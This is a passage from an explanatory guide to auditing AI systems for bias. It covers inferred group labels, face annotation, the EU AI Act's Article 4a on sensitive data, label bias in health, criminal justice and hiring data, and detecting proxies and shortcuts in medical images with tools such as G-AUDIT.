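Under the first policy, thresholding overstates the gap because it counts B's 30 successful applicants as members of A and A's 30 unsuccessful ones as members of B. Under the third, the lender treats neighbours differently by group, and thresholding understates the gap because it gives neighbours from both groups the same label. So differences between areas tend to inflate a thresholded gap, while treating members of B worse than their neighbours tends to shrink it. An analyst who sees only the inferred labels can't tell which effect is larger.

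The weighted estimate has a single source of error. Its average for group A is off by

−E[Cov(A, Y | Z)] / P(A),

where Y is 1 for an approval, A is 1 for a member of group A, and Z stands for the information used to infer the group. The covariance is positive if members of A do better than others with the same Z. In the third policy it is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.084 in each area, and dividing by A's half share of the population gives 0.168. The estimate for A is accordingly 63.2% instead of 80%.

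Both errors appear in real data. Chen and colleagues used location alone to infer race in about 17 million US mortgage applications, and found that thresholding overstated racial gaps in approval while weighting understated them. Raising the probability required to assign a label from 50% to 90% increased the overstatement, and raised the share of applicants with no label from 6.5% to 63%. Research cited in *STRATA* (2025) found that such errors biased measured approval gaps in small-business lending by up to 43%.

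Among North Carolina voters, assigned labels erred in the other direction. Pipal and colleagues found that labels from every tool they tried understated the gap in Democratic registration between White and Black voters, by 36% to 65%. An estimate from assigned labels is therefore not a safe upper or lower limit.

McCartan and colleagues offer a correction called BIRDiE, which uses the outcome as well as the name and address to estimate each group's rate. In their North Carolina data, the true gap in Democratic registration was 54.6 percentage points. The most popular existing method estimated it at 24.1 and BIRDiE at 48.5. BIRDiE assumes that people of the same race and place have the same outcomes whatever their surname. This assumption fails if an employer discriminates by name, which a hiring audit should look for. It also fails for women who married across racial lines, because they differ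 politically from other women of their race. Dasanaike found that BIRDiE nearly doubled the gap in party support between Asian men and women.

Auditors of a machine-learning system can also use group probabilities that take account of every feature the model uses. A weighted estimate of selection rates is then correct on average, because people with identical features get identical decisions whatever their group. To compare false negative rates, the probabilities must also take account of the label. Probabilities based only on name and address meet neither condition. To build ones that do, the auditor needs a sample of people whose group is known.

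### Labelling faces

Photographs rarely come with names and addresses, so auditors of image collections label what they can see. People label a sample by hand, and a model trained on it labels the rest. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) used this method on 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 photos of celebrities. Three annotators assigned each face a sex and a skin type on the Fitzpatrick scale, the dermatologists' scale used in *Gender Shades*. A model got the skin type right for 76% of the generated faces but at most 65% of the celebrities. A separate tool got the sex right for 94% and 97%, respectively.

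An ordinary statistical test treats these labels as correct. It rejects the claim that the groups match if chance alone would very rarely produce a difference as large as the one observed. With thousands of images, a small pattern in the labelling errors can be enough for a rejection. Lafargue and colleagues therefore build the error rate into the test. To check whether a dataset is half men and half women, they measure the tool's accuracy on hand-labelled images. If the tool is 90% accurate, they replace a random 10% of the labels with coin flips, run the test, repeat the process many times and take the middle result. When they compare skin types between men and women, they also swap some of the predicted men and women to allow for mistakes about sex.

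The correction changed 88 of the 126 results in the comparison of men and women, and 84 of those 88 became more lenient. Lafargue and colleagues accept that their method is conservative about reporting differences, because they don't want false alarms to discourage people from using it.

That leniency can hide a real imbalance. Suppose 60% of the people in a dataset are men and the tool is right about 90% of each sex. The labels will show 58% men, because the tool's mistakes pull the figure towards half. Replacing a tenth of the labels with coin flips lowers it further, to 57.2%. An auditor who knows the error rates can instead calculate the true share as (0.58 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.60. This requires separate error rates for each group, measured on images like those in the audit. After either correction, a test that finds no significant difference does not show that the dataset is balanced.

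The auditor must also choose between skin tone and race.

| Scale | What it records | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fitzpatrick | Six types, based on how skin reacts to sun and on hair and eye colour | Non-experts struggle to tell types III and IV apart, so Lafargue and colleagues merged them |
| Individual Typology Angle (ITA) | An angle calculated from the colour of skin pixels | Changes with the lighting |
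| Monk Skin Tone Scale | Ten shades | Many shades make it hard to separate groups |
| Census racial categories | Social groups such as White, Black or Asian | A photo shows only what an annotator perceives |

The individual typology angle (ITA) is arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π, where L* is the lightness of the skin in the photo and b* is its yellowness. If b* is 20, a lightness of 40 gives an ITA of about −27 degrees. A brighter photo of the same person might raise the lightness to 45 and the ITA to about −14 degrees. Lafargue and colleagues found an unusually high ITA for a face of type VI, the darkest skin type, and suspected that a bright photo was the cause.

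A skin-tone scale is suited to auditing cameras or medical images, where skin colour itself may cause errors. Racial categories are better suited to auditing discrimination, because people with the same skin tone can belong to different racial groups and face different treatment. The law prohibits discrimination by race as well as colour.

### Categories that leave people out

Even a more accurate tool can't identify people it has no category for. Pipal and colleagues cite a survey of 19,924 scholars in which every name-based tool misclassified all 139 nonbinary respondents, because the tools could output only "male" or "female". Lafargue and colleagues' annotators had the same two options, a limit the researchers regret.

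A merged category can hide differences between the groups within it. If a system rejects many Vietnamese applicants and few Indian ones, an audit of "Asian" applicants may find an average rejection rate and miss the difference. Keeping people's detailed answers and merging them only for the analysis lets an auditor check for such differences. But the detailed groups are smaller, so their members are easier to identify and their results are less certain.

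Disability is even harder to identify, because a name, an address or a face seldom reveals it. Guessing would be unreliable and intrusive, so in practice an auditor has to ask people or obtain their health records. Both methods bring the audit under stricter data-protection rules.

### Article 4a of the EU AI Act

European data-protection law gives extra protection to "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health, political opinions and some biometric data. Information about a disability usually counts as health data. The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems, the companies that develop them, use such data to look for bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of the Digital Omnibus, added Article 4a, which extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to providers and users of other AI systems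 and models. Both the developer of a hiring tool and an employer that buys it can therefore rely on this permission. Article 4a already applies, unlike the duties on training data in Article 10.

The permission covers only what is "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. For the newly included organisations, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to unlawful discrimination. Everyone who relies on the article must meet six conditions:

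- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under confidentiality duties, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
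- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have sufficed.

The ban on access by other parties may make it hard for an outside auditor to see the records. Deleting the data protects people, but an organisation may then have to collect it again to check whether the bias has returned. The article does not require the newly included organisations to test for bias, so an employer can lawfully ignore the permission.

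The regulation's preamble argues for the wider power by describing bias detection as a substantial public interest, because it protects people from discrimination. It also notes that bias can come from the organisation using a system as well as from its developer, and gives the example of a risk-scoring tool that keeps some groups from obtaining public permits. Comparing how such a tool treats ethnic groups requires some information about ethnicity, and BISG's errors show that guesses can be a poor substitute.

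The European Disability Forum (EDF), which represents disabled people's organisations, agrees that developers must find and correct bias but objects to this method. EDF's *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes* complains that organisations can use sensitive data without consent and will largely decide for themselves how much they need. It adds that a ban on re-use achieves little if nobody checks. EDF also fears unpaid "data extraction", in which a company could use recordings of sign language or atypical speech to improve a product that it alone owns. Such recordings capture a person's body and way of communicating. EDF reports that European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions warned that the change could normalise large-scale collection of sensitive data, and that more than 80 children's and mental health organisations and experts asked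 for children's data to be excluded.

The EU's data-protection authorities accepted the aim of making the AI Act easier to apply but insisted that this must not weaken fundamental rights, Mondaq reports. Their joint opinion of January 2026 asked for a strict necessity test, a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that its members also voted for safeguards to limit the power to strictly necessary cases.

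The final text includes the strict test and the deletion rule, but it does not require consent or exclude children's data. EDF's complaint about self-policing is also reasonable, since the organisation that wants the data is the first to judge whether it needs them. A regulator can examine the organisation's written reasons, but might not do so. An organisation can address much of the objection by going further than the article requires and asking for voluntary self-reports, explaining the test to the people concerned, and letting disabled people's organisations help decide what to collect.

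## Checking what the labels measure

Label bias can cause a model to discriminate even when the dataset matches its reference population exactly and records everyone's group correctly. In the hiring example, a model that accurately predicts managers' ratings will underrate members of group B if the managers do.

### A hospital algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case is a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for the programme, and doctors considered those above the 55th for enrolment. The algorithm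 did not use race. Its label was a patient's total medical cost over the year, used as a proxy for medical need.

The researchers also had the patients' medical records, so they could compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients' test results also showed more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

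Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a selection without this gap. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the Black and White patients near the threshold were equally sick. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers got that figure by swapping patients, not by retraining the algorithm. In a separate experiment, they trained three new models on the same kind of data with different labels. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

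| Label | Black share of patients | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share, while the other columns changed much less. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess chronic conditions that Black patients had at equal scores by 84%.

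Doctors' judgement corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores.

### Why a check on cost would have passed the system

The algorithm's scores were well calibrated for cost, meaning that Black and White patients with equal scores went on to have roughly equal costs. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

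The bias lay in the relation between cost and health. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients.

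If R is the score, C the cost and H a measure of illness, a check on cost asks whether

E[C | R, Black] = E[C | R, White],

where E means the average. A programme for the sickest patients needs the same equation to hold for H, and the first equation doesn't guarantee the second.

An invented example shows how much they can differ. Groups A and B have 100 patients each and are equally sick, but doctors provide $2,000 of care per condition in group A and $1,500 in group B. A model predicts every patient's cost exactly, and the hospital offers extra care to anyone whose predicted cost is at least $6,000.

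| Chronic conditions | Patients in each group | Cost in A | Cost in B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $2,000 | $1,500 | Nobody |
| 2 | 20 | $4,000 | $3,000 | Nobody |
| 3 | 15 | $6,000 | $4,500 | A only |
| 4 | 10 | $8,000 | $6,000 | A and B |
| 5 | 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 | A and B |

The hospital selects 30 people from A and 15 from B, an impact ratio of 0.5. The model makes no errors when judged by cost. If having three conditions counts as needing extra care, its false negative rate is 0% in group A and 50% in group B. Adding more records from group B would not help, because they would show the same lower costs. Hiding group membership from the model might not help either, because past bills already reflect the lower spending.

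### Four steps for auditing a label

1. **Name the quantity of interest.** The auditor writes it down before looking at which data are available. "Patients who would benefit most from extra care" and "patients who will cost most" are different targets.
2. **Trace how the label was made.** A diagnosis appears in a record only if a patient sought care, a doctor ordered a test and someone entered the result. The auditor asks at each step whether groups might fare differently.
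3. **Compare the label with a better measure on a sample.** An employer could have reviewers grade the work of 200 employees without knowing who produced it. The auditor then checks whether people who do equally good work get equal ratings in both groups. The sample must include people with negative labels, or it will miss the good workers whom managers underrated.
4. **Try alternative labels.** The auditor trains a model on each plausible label and compares whom it selects, as in the hospital experiment.

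A small sample can be enough to compare labels. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) took 1,024 patients from the hospital data, half of them Black, and estimated how many records a model would need to learn the pattern in each group. Among high-risk patients, the estimates for Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the label was total cost, but the difference was not statistically significant when the label was chronic conditions. The method only ranks labels the auditor already has, so it can't supply a good one if they are all poor.

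### Arrests in place of offences

Courts use scores that predict whether a person will be arrested again, but public safety depends on whether the person will offend again. Many researchers have regarded arrests for violent crime as a fairly unbiased measure of offending, because police have less discretion over them than over drug or traffic arrests. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) tested this view on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police recorded in 16 US states.

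| Share of offences that led to an arrest | White offenders | Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| All violent offences | 56% | 42% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |

The gap is contrary to the common expectation that arrest data exaggerate offending by Black people. Much of it comes from differences between places. In Memphis, 89% of recorded offenders in simple assaults were Black, and 26% of these assaults led to an arrest. In the Nashville area, 57% of the offenders were Black, and 54% of the assaults led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. The data leave out crimes that nobody reported.

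For drug offences the bias can go the other way. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) cites research from Seattle in which concentrating police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did. An auditor therefore has to measure the direction of label bias for each type of offence.

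Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also show that label bias can make extra features harmful. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person is more likely to be arrested again but has probably committed fewer offences, since each one carried a higher risk of arrest. Adding the neighbourhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. Under fairly general conditions, a developer should leave out a feature if, among otherwise similar people, its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. In a synthetic version of the hospital data, a model trained on cost found more high-need patients, and more Black patients, when the researchers removed past spending and demographic details.

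### Past decisions in place of merit

Employers and universities often train models on their own past evaluations. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured what happens when those evaluations favour men. They took 1,112 real applications to a master's programme, each with a score from 4 to 20, and treated these scores as correct. They then raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of b points, and trained models on the altered scores. The models' inputs were embeddings of the applications, which are lists of numbers that represent text, and did not include gender as a feature.

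When b reached 2.5, the share of women in the top fifth fell to almost zero. Isley and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage that a model gives to an application with male cues, such as names and pronouns, over the same application with female cues:

advantage = baseline + 2b × 0.91.

The 0.91 is how much the estimated probability that the applicant is a man rises when the cues change from female to male. The baseline was −0.64, a slight preference for women, so a b of 2.5 gives men an advantage of about 3.9 points.

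Isley and colleagues had more success with features built by having a language model score each application on 396 criteria that admissions staff considered relevant. Models trained on these features had almost no gender bias at any value of b. The remedy worked less well when the researchers instead altered the scores to reward degrees in economics, business and engineering, which more men hold. The quality of the selected class fell because the rewarded subjects were themselves among the criteria.

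### Missed diagnoses

Developers of medical models often label untested patients as healthy. If doctors test one group less, more of its sick members get the wrong label. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared Black and White emergency patients at two US hospitals, matched on age, sex, complaint and urgency. White patients were more likely to get a complete blood count, by 1.7 percentage points at one hospital and 2.0 at the other. Black patients were about 2 points more likely to get a troponin test, which checks for heart damage. These gaps are small, and the study could not establish which tests the patients needed.

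Unequal testing can make a model perform better for one group than another when symptoms, or what they indicate, differ between the groups. For example, a heart attack can look different in women and men. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) shows that if two groups have the same mix of symptoms and the same risk for each symptom, the model can't tell the groups apart and performs equally well on both, even if one is tested less.

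The errors are larger for Alzheimer's disease. *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease* (Tran, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares diagnoses recorded by UCLA's health system in California with estimates from studies that assessed people in person.

| Group | Recorded | Estimated true share | Recorded ÷ estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.3% | 10% | 43% |
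| African American | 5.8% | 18.6% | 31% |
| Hispanic | 4.3% | 14% | 31% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 53% |

The estimates come from other populations, so the last column is approximate. Tran and colleagues trained a model that treated undiagnosed patients as unknown instead of healthy, and used the estimates to decide how many of them to count as probable cases. The model found 77% to 81% of likely cases in each group, while ordinary models found 39% to 53%. The team identified likely cases from related diagnoses and medicines because nobody had examined the patients again. Genetic risk scores supported the predictions for every group except African Americans.

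### Annotators who disagree

For some labels, no test could settle the true answer. Companies pay annotators to rate whether a comment is toxic or an image harmful, and annotators often disagree. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.27 for a large set of toxicity ratings and 0.24 for a set of safety ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Annotators' backgrounds helped predict the toxicity ratings but were of little use in predicting the safety ratings. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026), a study of polarised ratings of toxicity and hate speech, links the polarisation to annotators' ethnicity in all but one of its datasets.

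Annotators from the group that a comment targets often rate its toxicity differently from outsiders, and the direction of the difference depends on the group. *ModelCitizens* (2025) found that outsiders gave lower toxicity ratings than insiders to content about Asian people, but higher ratings to content about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women. A filter trained on outsiders' ratings could therefore miss abuse of Asian people and remove posts that Black readers find harmless. Groups can also disagree about content that isn't about them. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful than men did, and the difference barely changed after the researchers removed 350 sexual and gender-related items.

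Majority voting hides these differences. If 20% of annotators belong to the targeted group and three random annotators rate each comment, members of the group form a majority on only about 10% of comments. An auditor should ask for the individual ratings, compare them by annotator background, and find out who decided whose judgement would count.

Developers also use language models to label data. They often check precision, the share of flagged cases that are correct. Suppose a model finds 90 of 100 true cases in group A and 50 of 100 in group B, with no false alarms. Its precision is 100% in both groups, although it misses five times as many cases in B. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) therefore recommends checking recall, the share of true cases found, in each group. In its LinkedIn data, the missed cases were mostly better-paid people. These cases accounted for all of the bias in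 the estimated effect, and a larger sample would not have removed that bias.

### When there is no better measure

Label bias can't be detected from the labels alone. If 15% of group B has a recorded illness, the true share may be 15% with every case recorded, or 30% with only half recorded. A model's behaviour isn't enough to establish label bias either. Amazon's experimental hiring tool penalised CVs that contained the word "women's", and most accounts blame biased past decisions. Isley and colleagues point out that accurate labels could have led to the same penalty if the data lacked some job-relevant feature correlated with gender.

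Fairness corrections that rely on a biased label inherit its bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates lending data with a biased label and finds that every fairness constraint that relied on the label failed. Leaving out the protected attribute helped, but in the simulation that attribute affected only the label, whereas real features usually carry some information about group membership.

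An auditor without a better measure can still test how much label bias it would take to change a conclusion. In the hiring example, the model missed 12 of the 30 people in group B with good ratings, a false negative rate of 40%. Suppose managers were wrong about 10 of the 63 people in group B who had poor ratings and scored below the model's threshold. The model would then have missed 22 of 40 good workers, or 55%. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) develops a formal version of this test and shows, on two criminal justice datasets, that even small biases in the labels could call a fairness finding into question.

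### The target as a policy decision

The hospital algorithm's developer had a reason to predict cost, since the care programme was partly meant to save money. A hospital that wants to prevent emergencies might predict avoidable cost instead, and one that wants to help the sickest patients might predict chronic conditions. A hospital can't choose between these aims by comparing the models' accuracy, because each model predicts something different.

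In *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) conclude that an audit should examine the target before testing the model. They describe the hospital system as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and warn that an audit that accepts the target can give technical approval to an unequal policy. They want auditors to record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered, which proxies they used and what would happen without automation. They also want people affected by the system to have a say in its objective before anyone uses it.

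Auditors can examine a target even if they have no mandate to set health or hiring policy. An auditor can show hospital managers that predicting chronic conditions instead of total cost would raise the Black share of the highest-scoring patients from 14.1% to 26.7%, and lower that group's share of total costs from 16.5% to 12.1%. The managers then have to defend their choice openly. Starting with the target also saves work, because if the managers change it, the auditor will have to repeat any tests already run against the old label.

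## Finding proxies and shortcuts in the data

Once the label is settled, the auditor examines the features that a model will use to predict it. A feature can be a proxy for a protected attribute, a shortcut, or both. A proxy carries information about group membership, as a postcode does in a segregated city. A shortcut predicts the label in the training data for reasons that will not hold when the model is used.

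### Why deleting the attribute fails

Developers often try to make a model fair by deleting race or sex from its training data, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness, or blindness. It fails when other features reveal the deleted attribute. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) calls this problem "redundant encoding" and gives the well-known example of redlining, in which lenders refuse services to whole neighbourhoods, generally because the residents are poor or people of colour.

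Suppose the employer in the hiring example deletes group membership but keeps each person's home district. Managers gave good ratings to 50% of group A and 30% of group B, and these rates were the same in both districts.

| District | Employees from A | Employees from B | Share with good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 80 | 20 | 46% |
| South | 20 | 80 | 34% |

District predicts ratings here only because it is correlated with group. A model given only the district will predict a 46% chance of a good rating for anyone from North and 34% for anyone from South. If the employer interviews everyone with a predicted chance above 40%, and its applicants live where its employees do, it will interview 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.25, although members of B got good ratings 0.6 times as often as members of A.

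Features that reveal less than a district does can also serve as proxies. *State of the Art in Fair ML* (2018) points out that rich datasets usually contain many features slightly correlated with the protected attribute, and that a model can combine them. For example, a dataset might have yes-or-no features that are each "yes" for 60% of group A and 40% of group B, and otherwise unrelated. Guessing a person's group from the majority of the answers would then be right 60% of the time with one feature, 68% with five, 85% with 25 and 98% with 101.

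Some developers keep the protected attribute in the model, find that its effect is not statistically significant, and conclude that the model is fair. *The Pursuit of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), which grew out of work on a child-welfare model, explains why this is a mistake. The test shows only whether the attribute adds information after the model has accounted for every other feature. If those features already reveal a person's group, the attribute will add very little.

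Deleting every correlated feature as well is seldom practical, because each deletion also removes information that helps prediction, as *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) notes. Blindness still has legal appeal in the United States because, according to *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021), people often say that it avoids disparate treatment, which covers intentional discrimination and decisions explicitly based on a protected attribute. But a blind model can still have a disparate impact, which depends on outcomes. The review *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) concludes that blindness reduces explicit bias but is generally not enough for fairness.

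### Predicting the attribute from the features

An auditor can test how much the remaining features reveal about a person's group by training a separate model to predict the group from them. The auditor trains the model on some of the people whose group is on record and checks its predictions on the rest. Repeating the test without the district, or without any other suspect feature, shows how much that feature contributes.

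The usual measure of success is the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen member of group B than to a randomly chosen member of group A, with ties counting as half. Suppose two members of B score 0.9 and 0.4, and two members of A score 0.6 and 0.2. The member of B has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the hiring example, the district alone gives an AUC of 0.80. For a diagnostic model, the AUC compares sick patients with healthy ones in the same way.

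Group labels inferred from names and addresses are a poor basis for this test. If the auditor used the address to guess a person's group, a model given the district will partly predict that guess instead of the person's actual group.

A high AUC shows that a model could infer group membership, but not that it does so or that this changes its decisions. Researchers have studied these two questions most closely in medical imaging.

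### Race in medical images

Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that standard neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, even on images from hospitals that supplied no training data. Radiologists had generally believed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray. The researchers then tested whether known differences between patients could explain the predictions.

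| Information given to the model | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.91–0.99 |
| Chest CT scan | 0.87–0.96 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.52–0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

The information about race was spread across the X-ray. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. The networks still identified Black patients with an AUC of about 0.95 after the information about bone density was removed. They did better than chance even on images shrunk to 4 by 4 pixels, and they could still identify race in images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible.

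Later research points to the way hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite one study that found that the patient's position relative to the machine was a major contributor, and another that predicted race using only the number of pixels at each shade of grey. *RadDiff* (2026) compared X-rays of White and Asian patients and attributed race prediction largely to non-biological differences, though it used only images that a classifier had sorted with more than 95% confidence. Equipment and location can't fully explain the predictions, because Gichoya and colleagues still got strong results when all the images came from one hospital or one type of machine.

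### Do diagnostic models use race?

A neural network that diagnoses X-rays converts each image into an embedding, which its last layer uses to make the diagnosis. After training the network on diagnoses, researchers can freeze it and test whether the embedding predicts a patient's sex, age or race. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) did this and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.93, age with 0.82 and race with 0.77, although nobody had trained the network to recognise any of them.

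Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, showed why being able to predict race from a model's embeddings is weak evidence that the model uses race. They predicted race with AUCs of 0.78 to 0.80 from the embeddings of a network trained to detect disease, and 0.77 to 0.79 from those of a network trained only on the everyday photographs in ImageNet. The ImageNet network was never trained on X-rays, so it can't have learned to rely on race when reading them. Even a network with random weights reached 0.67 to 0.75. An embedding with no trace of race would, however, show that the model can't be using it.

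Glocker and colleagues also retested their disease model on samples balanced for race, age and the frequency of disease. In one of their two datasets, the racial gaps in recognising healthy X-rays disappeared, which suggests that differences between the patient groups had caused them. Gaps remained for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), which the model found in 72% of the Black patients and 78% of the White patients who had it.

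Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found stronger signs that models use the demographic information they encode. They trained 3,456 chest X-ray models with different settings, then measured how well each model's embeddings predicted patients' demographic group and how much its error rates differed between groups. Models that encoded more demographic information tended to have larger gaps in error rates. The correlation was 0.82 for age when models looked for healthy X-rays, and 0.71 for race when they looked for pleural effusion. Models selected for encoding the least demographic information also had smaller gaps at new hospitals than models selected for having the smallest gaps at the original one. These are correlations across models, so some training settings may have increased both the encoding and the gaps.

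A more direct approach is to remove an attribute from the embedding and see whether diagnosis gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this with 230,697 X-rays and six general-purpose image networks in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*.

| Attribute | AUC for recovering it from the embedding | Fall in diagnostic AUC after removal |
|---|---|---|
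| Sex | 0.94 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.77 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was harder to recover than race, yet removing it reduced accuracy 12 times as much as removing race did, because heart failure is closely related to several of the conditions the models had to find. Removing race also barely improved fairness, with the average gap in diagnostic AUC between the best-served and worst-served racial groups going from 0.071 to 0.070. Kim and colleagues think this gap mostly reflects how conditions appear and how common they are in each group, along with the uncertainty of small samples. They saw the same pattern in CheXzero. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* had found that this model missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients, with larger gaps between groups than radiologists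 showed.

The two studies are compatible. Yang and colleagues trained whole networks to make each diagnosis, so the networks could learn shortcuts. Kim and colleagues left their networks frozen and trained only the last step. They also removed only the information about race that a weighted sum can use, and a more flexible model could still recover race afterwards with an AUC of 0.91. Race may therefore matter more in a network that a hospital has fully retrained.

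Changing the images has had modest effects so far. When Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs, the AUC for race at a second hospital fell from 0.623 to 0.593 and diagnostic AUC barely changed. The average racial difference in diagnostic AUC fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at the second hospital but rose slightly at the original one, from 0.033 to 0.035. An auditor therefore can't tell whether results are fair from the AUC for race and has to compare error rates directly.

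### How G-AUDIT ranks shortcuts

Shortcuts often come from how people collected the data. *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (ICT&health, 2026), a summary of research at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration, describes skin images from two clinics, one of which mainly treated patients at high risk of cancer. The clinics used different cameras, and one regularly placed a ruler next to the lesion. A model could learn to associate the camera or the ruler with cancer, then fail on a photo from a patient's phone.

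*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025), which *npj Digital Medicine* had published by July 2026, describes G-AUDIT, a tool that looks for proxies and shortcuts in the data before anyone trains a diagnostic model. The tool gives each recorded attribute two scores.

**Utility** measures how much information the attribute gives about the label. It is based on mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

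| | Malignant | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Camera 1 | 40 | 10 |
| Camera 2 | 10 | 40 |

The formula for an attribute A and a label Y is

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A),

where H is Shannon entropy, here with logarithms to base 2, and H(Y | A) is the average entropy that remains once A is known. Half the images are malignant, so the uncertainty at the start is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. For someone who knows the camera, the odds are 80 to 20 and the uncertainty is 0.72 bits. The mutual information is 0.28 bits. It would be 0 if each camera had taken 25 images of each kind, and 1 if one camera had taken all the malignant images. G-AUDIT also adjusts for the number of categories, because an attribute with many categories can match the label by chance.

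**Detectability** measures how well a model can recover the attribute from the input. The auditor uses cross-validation, dividing the images into, say, five parts, training a model on four of them to recognise the camera, and using it to predict the camera for each image in the fifth. Repeating this with each part held out in turn gives every image a prediction from a model that did not train on it. Detectability is the mutual information between the predicted and true cameras.

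A model trained to predict the camera could do so by recognising cancer, since most images from camera 1 are malignant. G-AUDIT prevents this by training separate models on malignant and benign images. It omits this step if the input causes the label, as when a patient's condition leads to death, because splitting patients by outcome could then create a false link. For example, among patients who died, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injury and disease are unrelated among patients in general.

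An attribute is a shortcut risk only if both scores are high. A model could not use the camera to predict cancer if both cameras had photographed the same share of cancers, or if the images showed no trace of the camera.

### What G-AUDIT found

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignant or benign as the label.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
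|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour (Fitzpatrick scale) | 0.000 | 0.424 |

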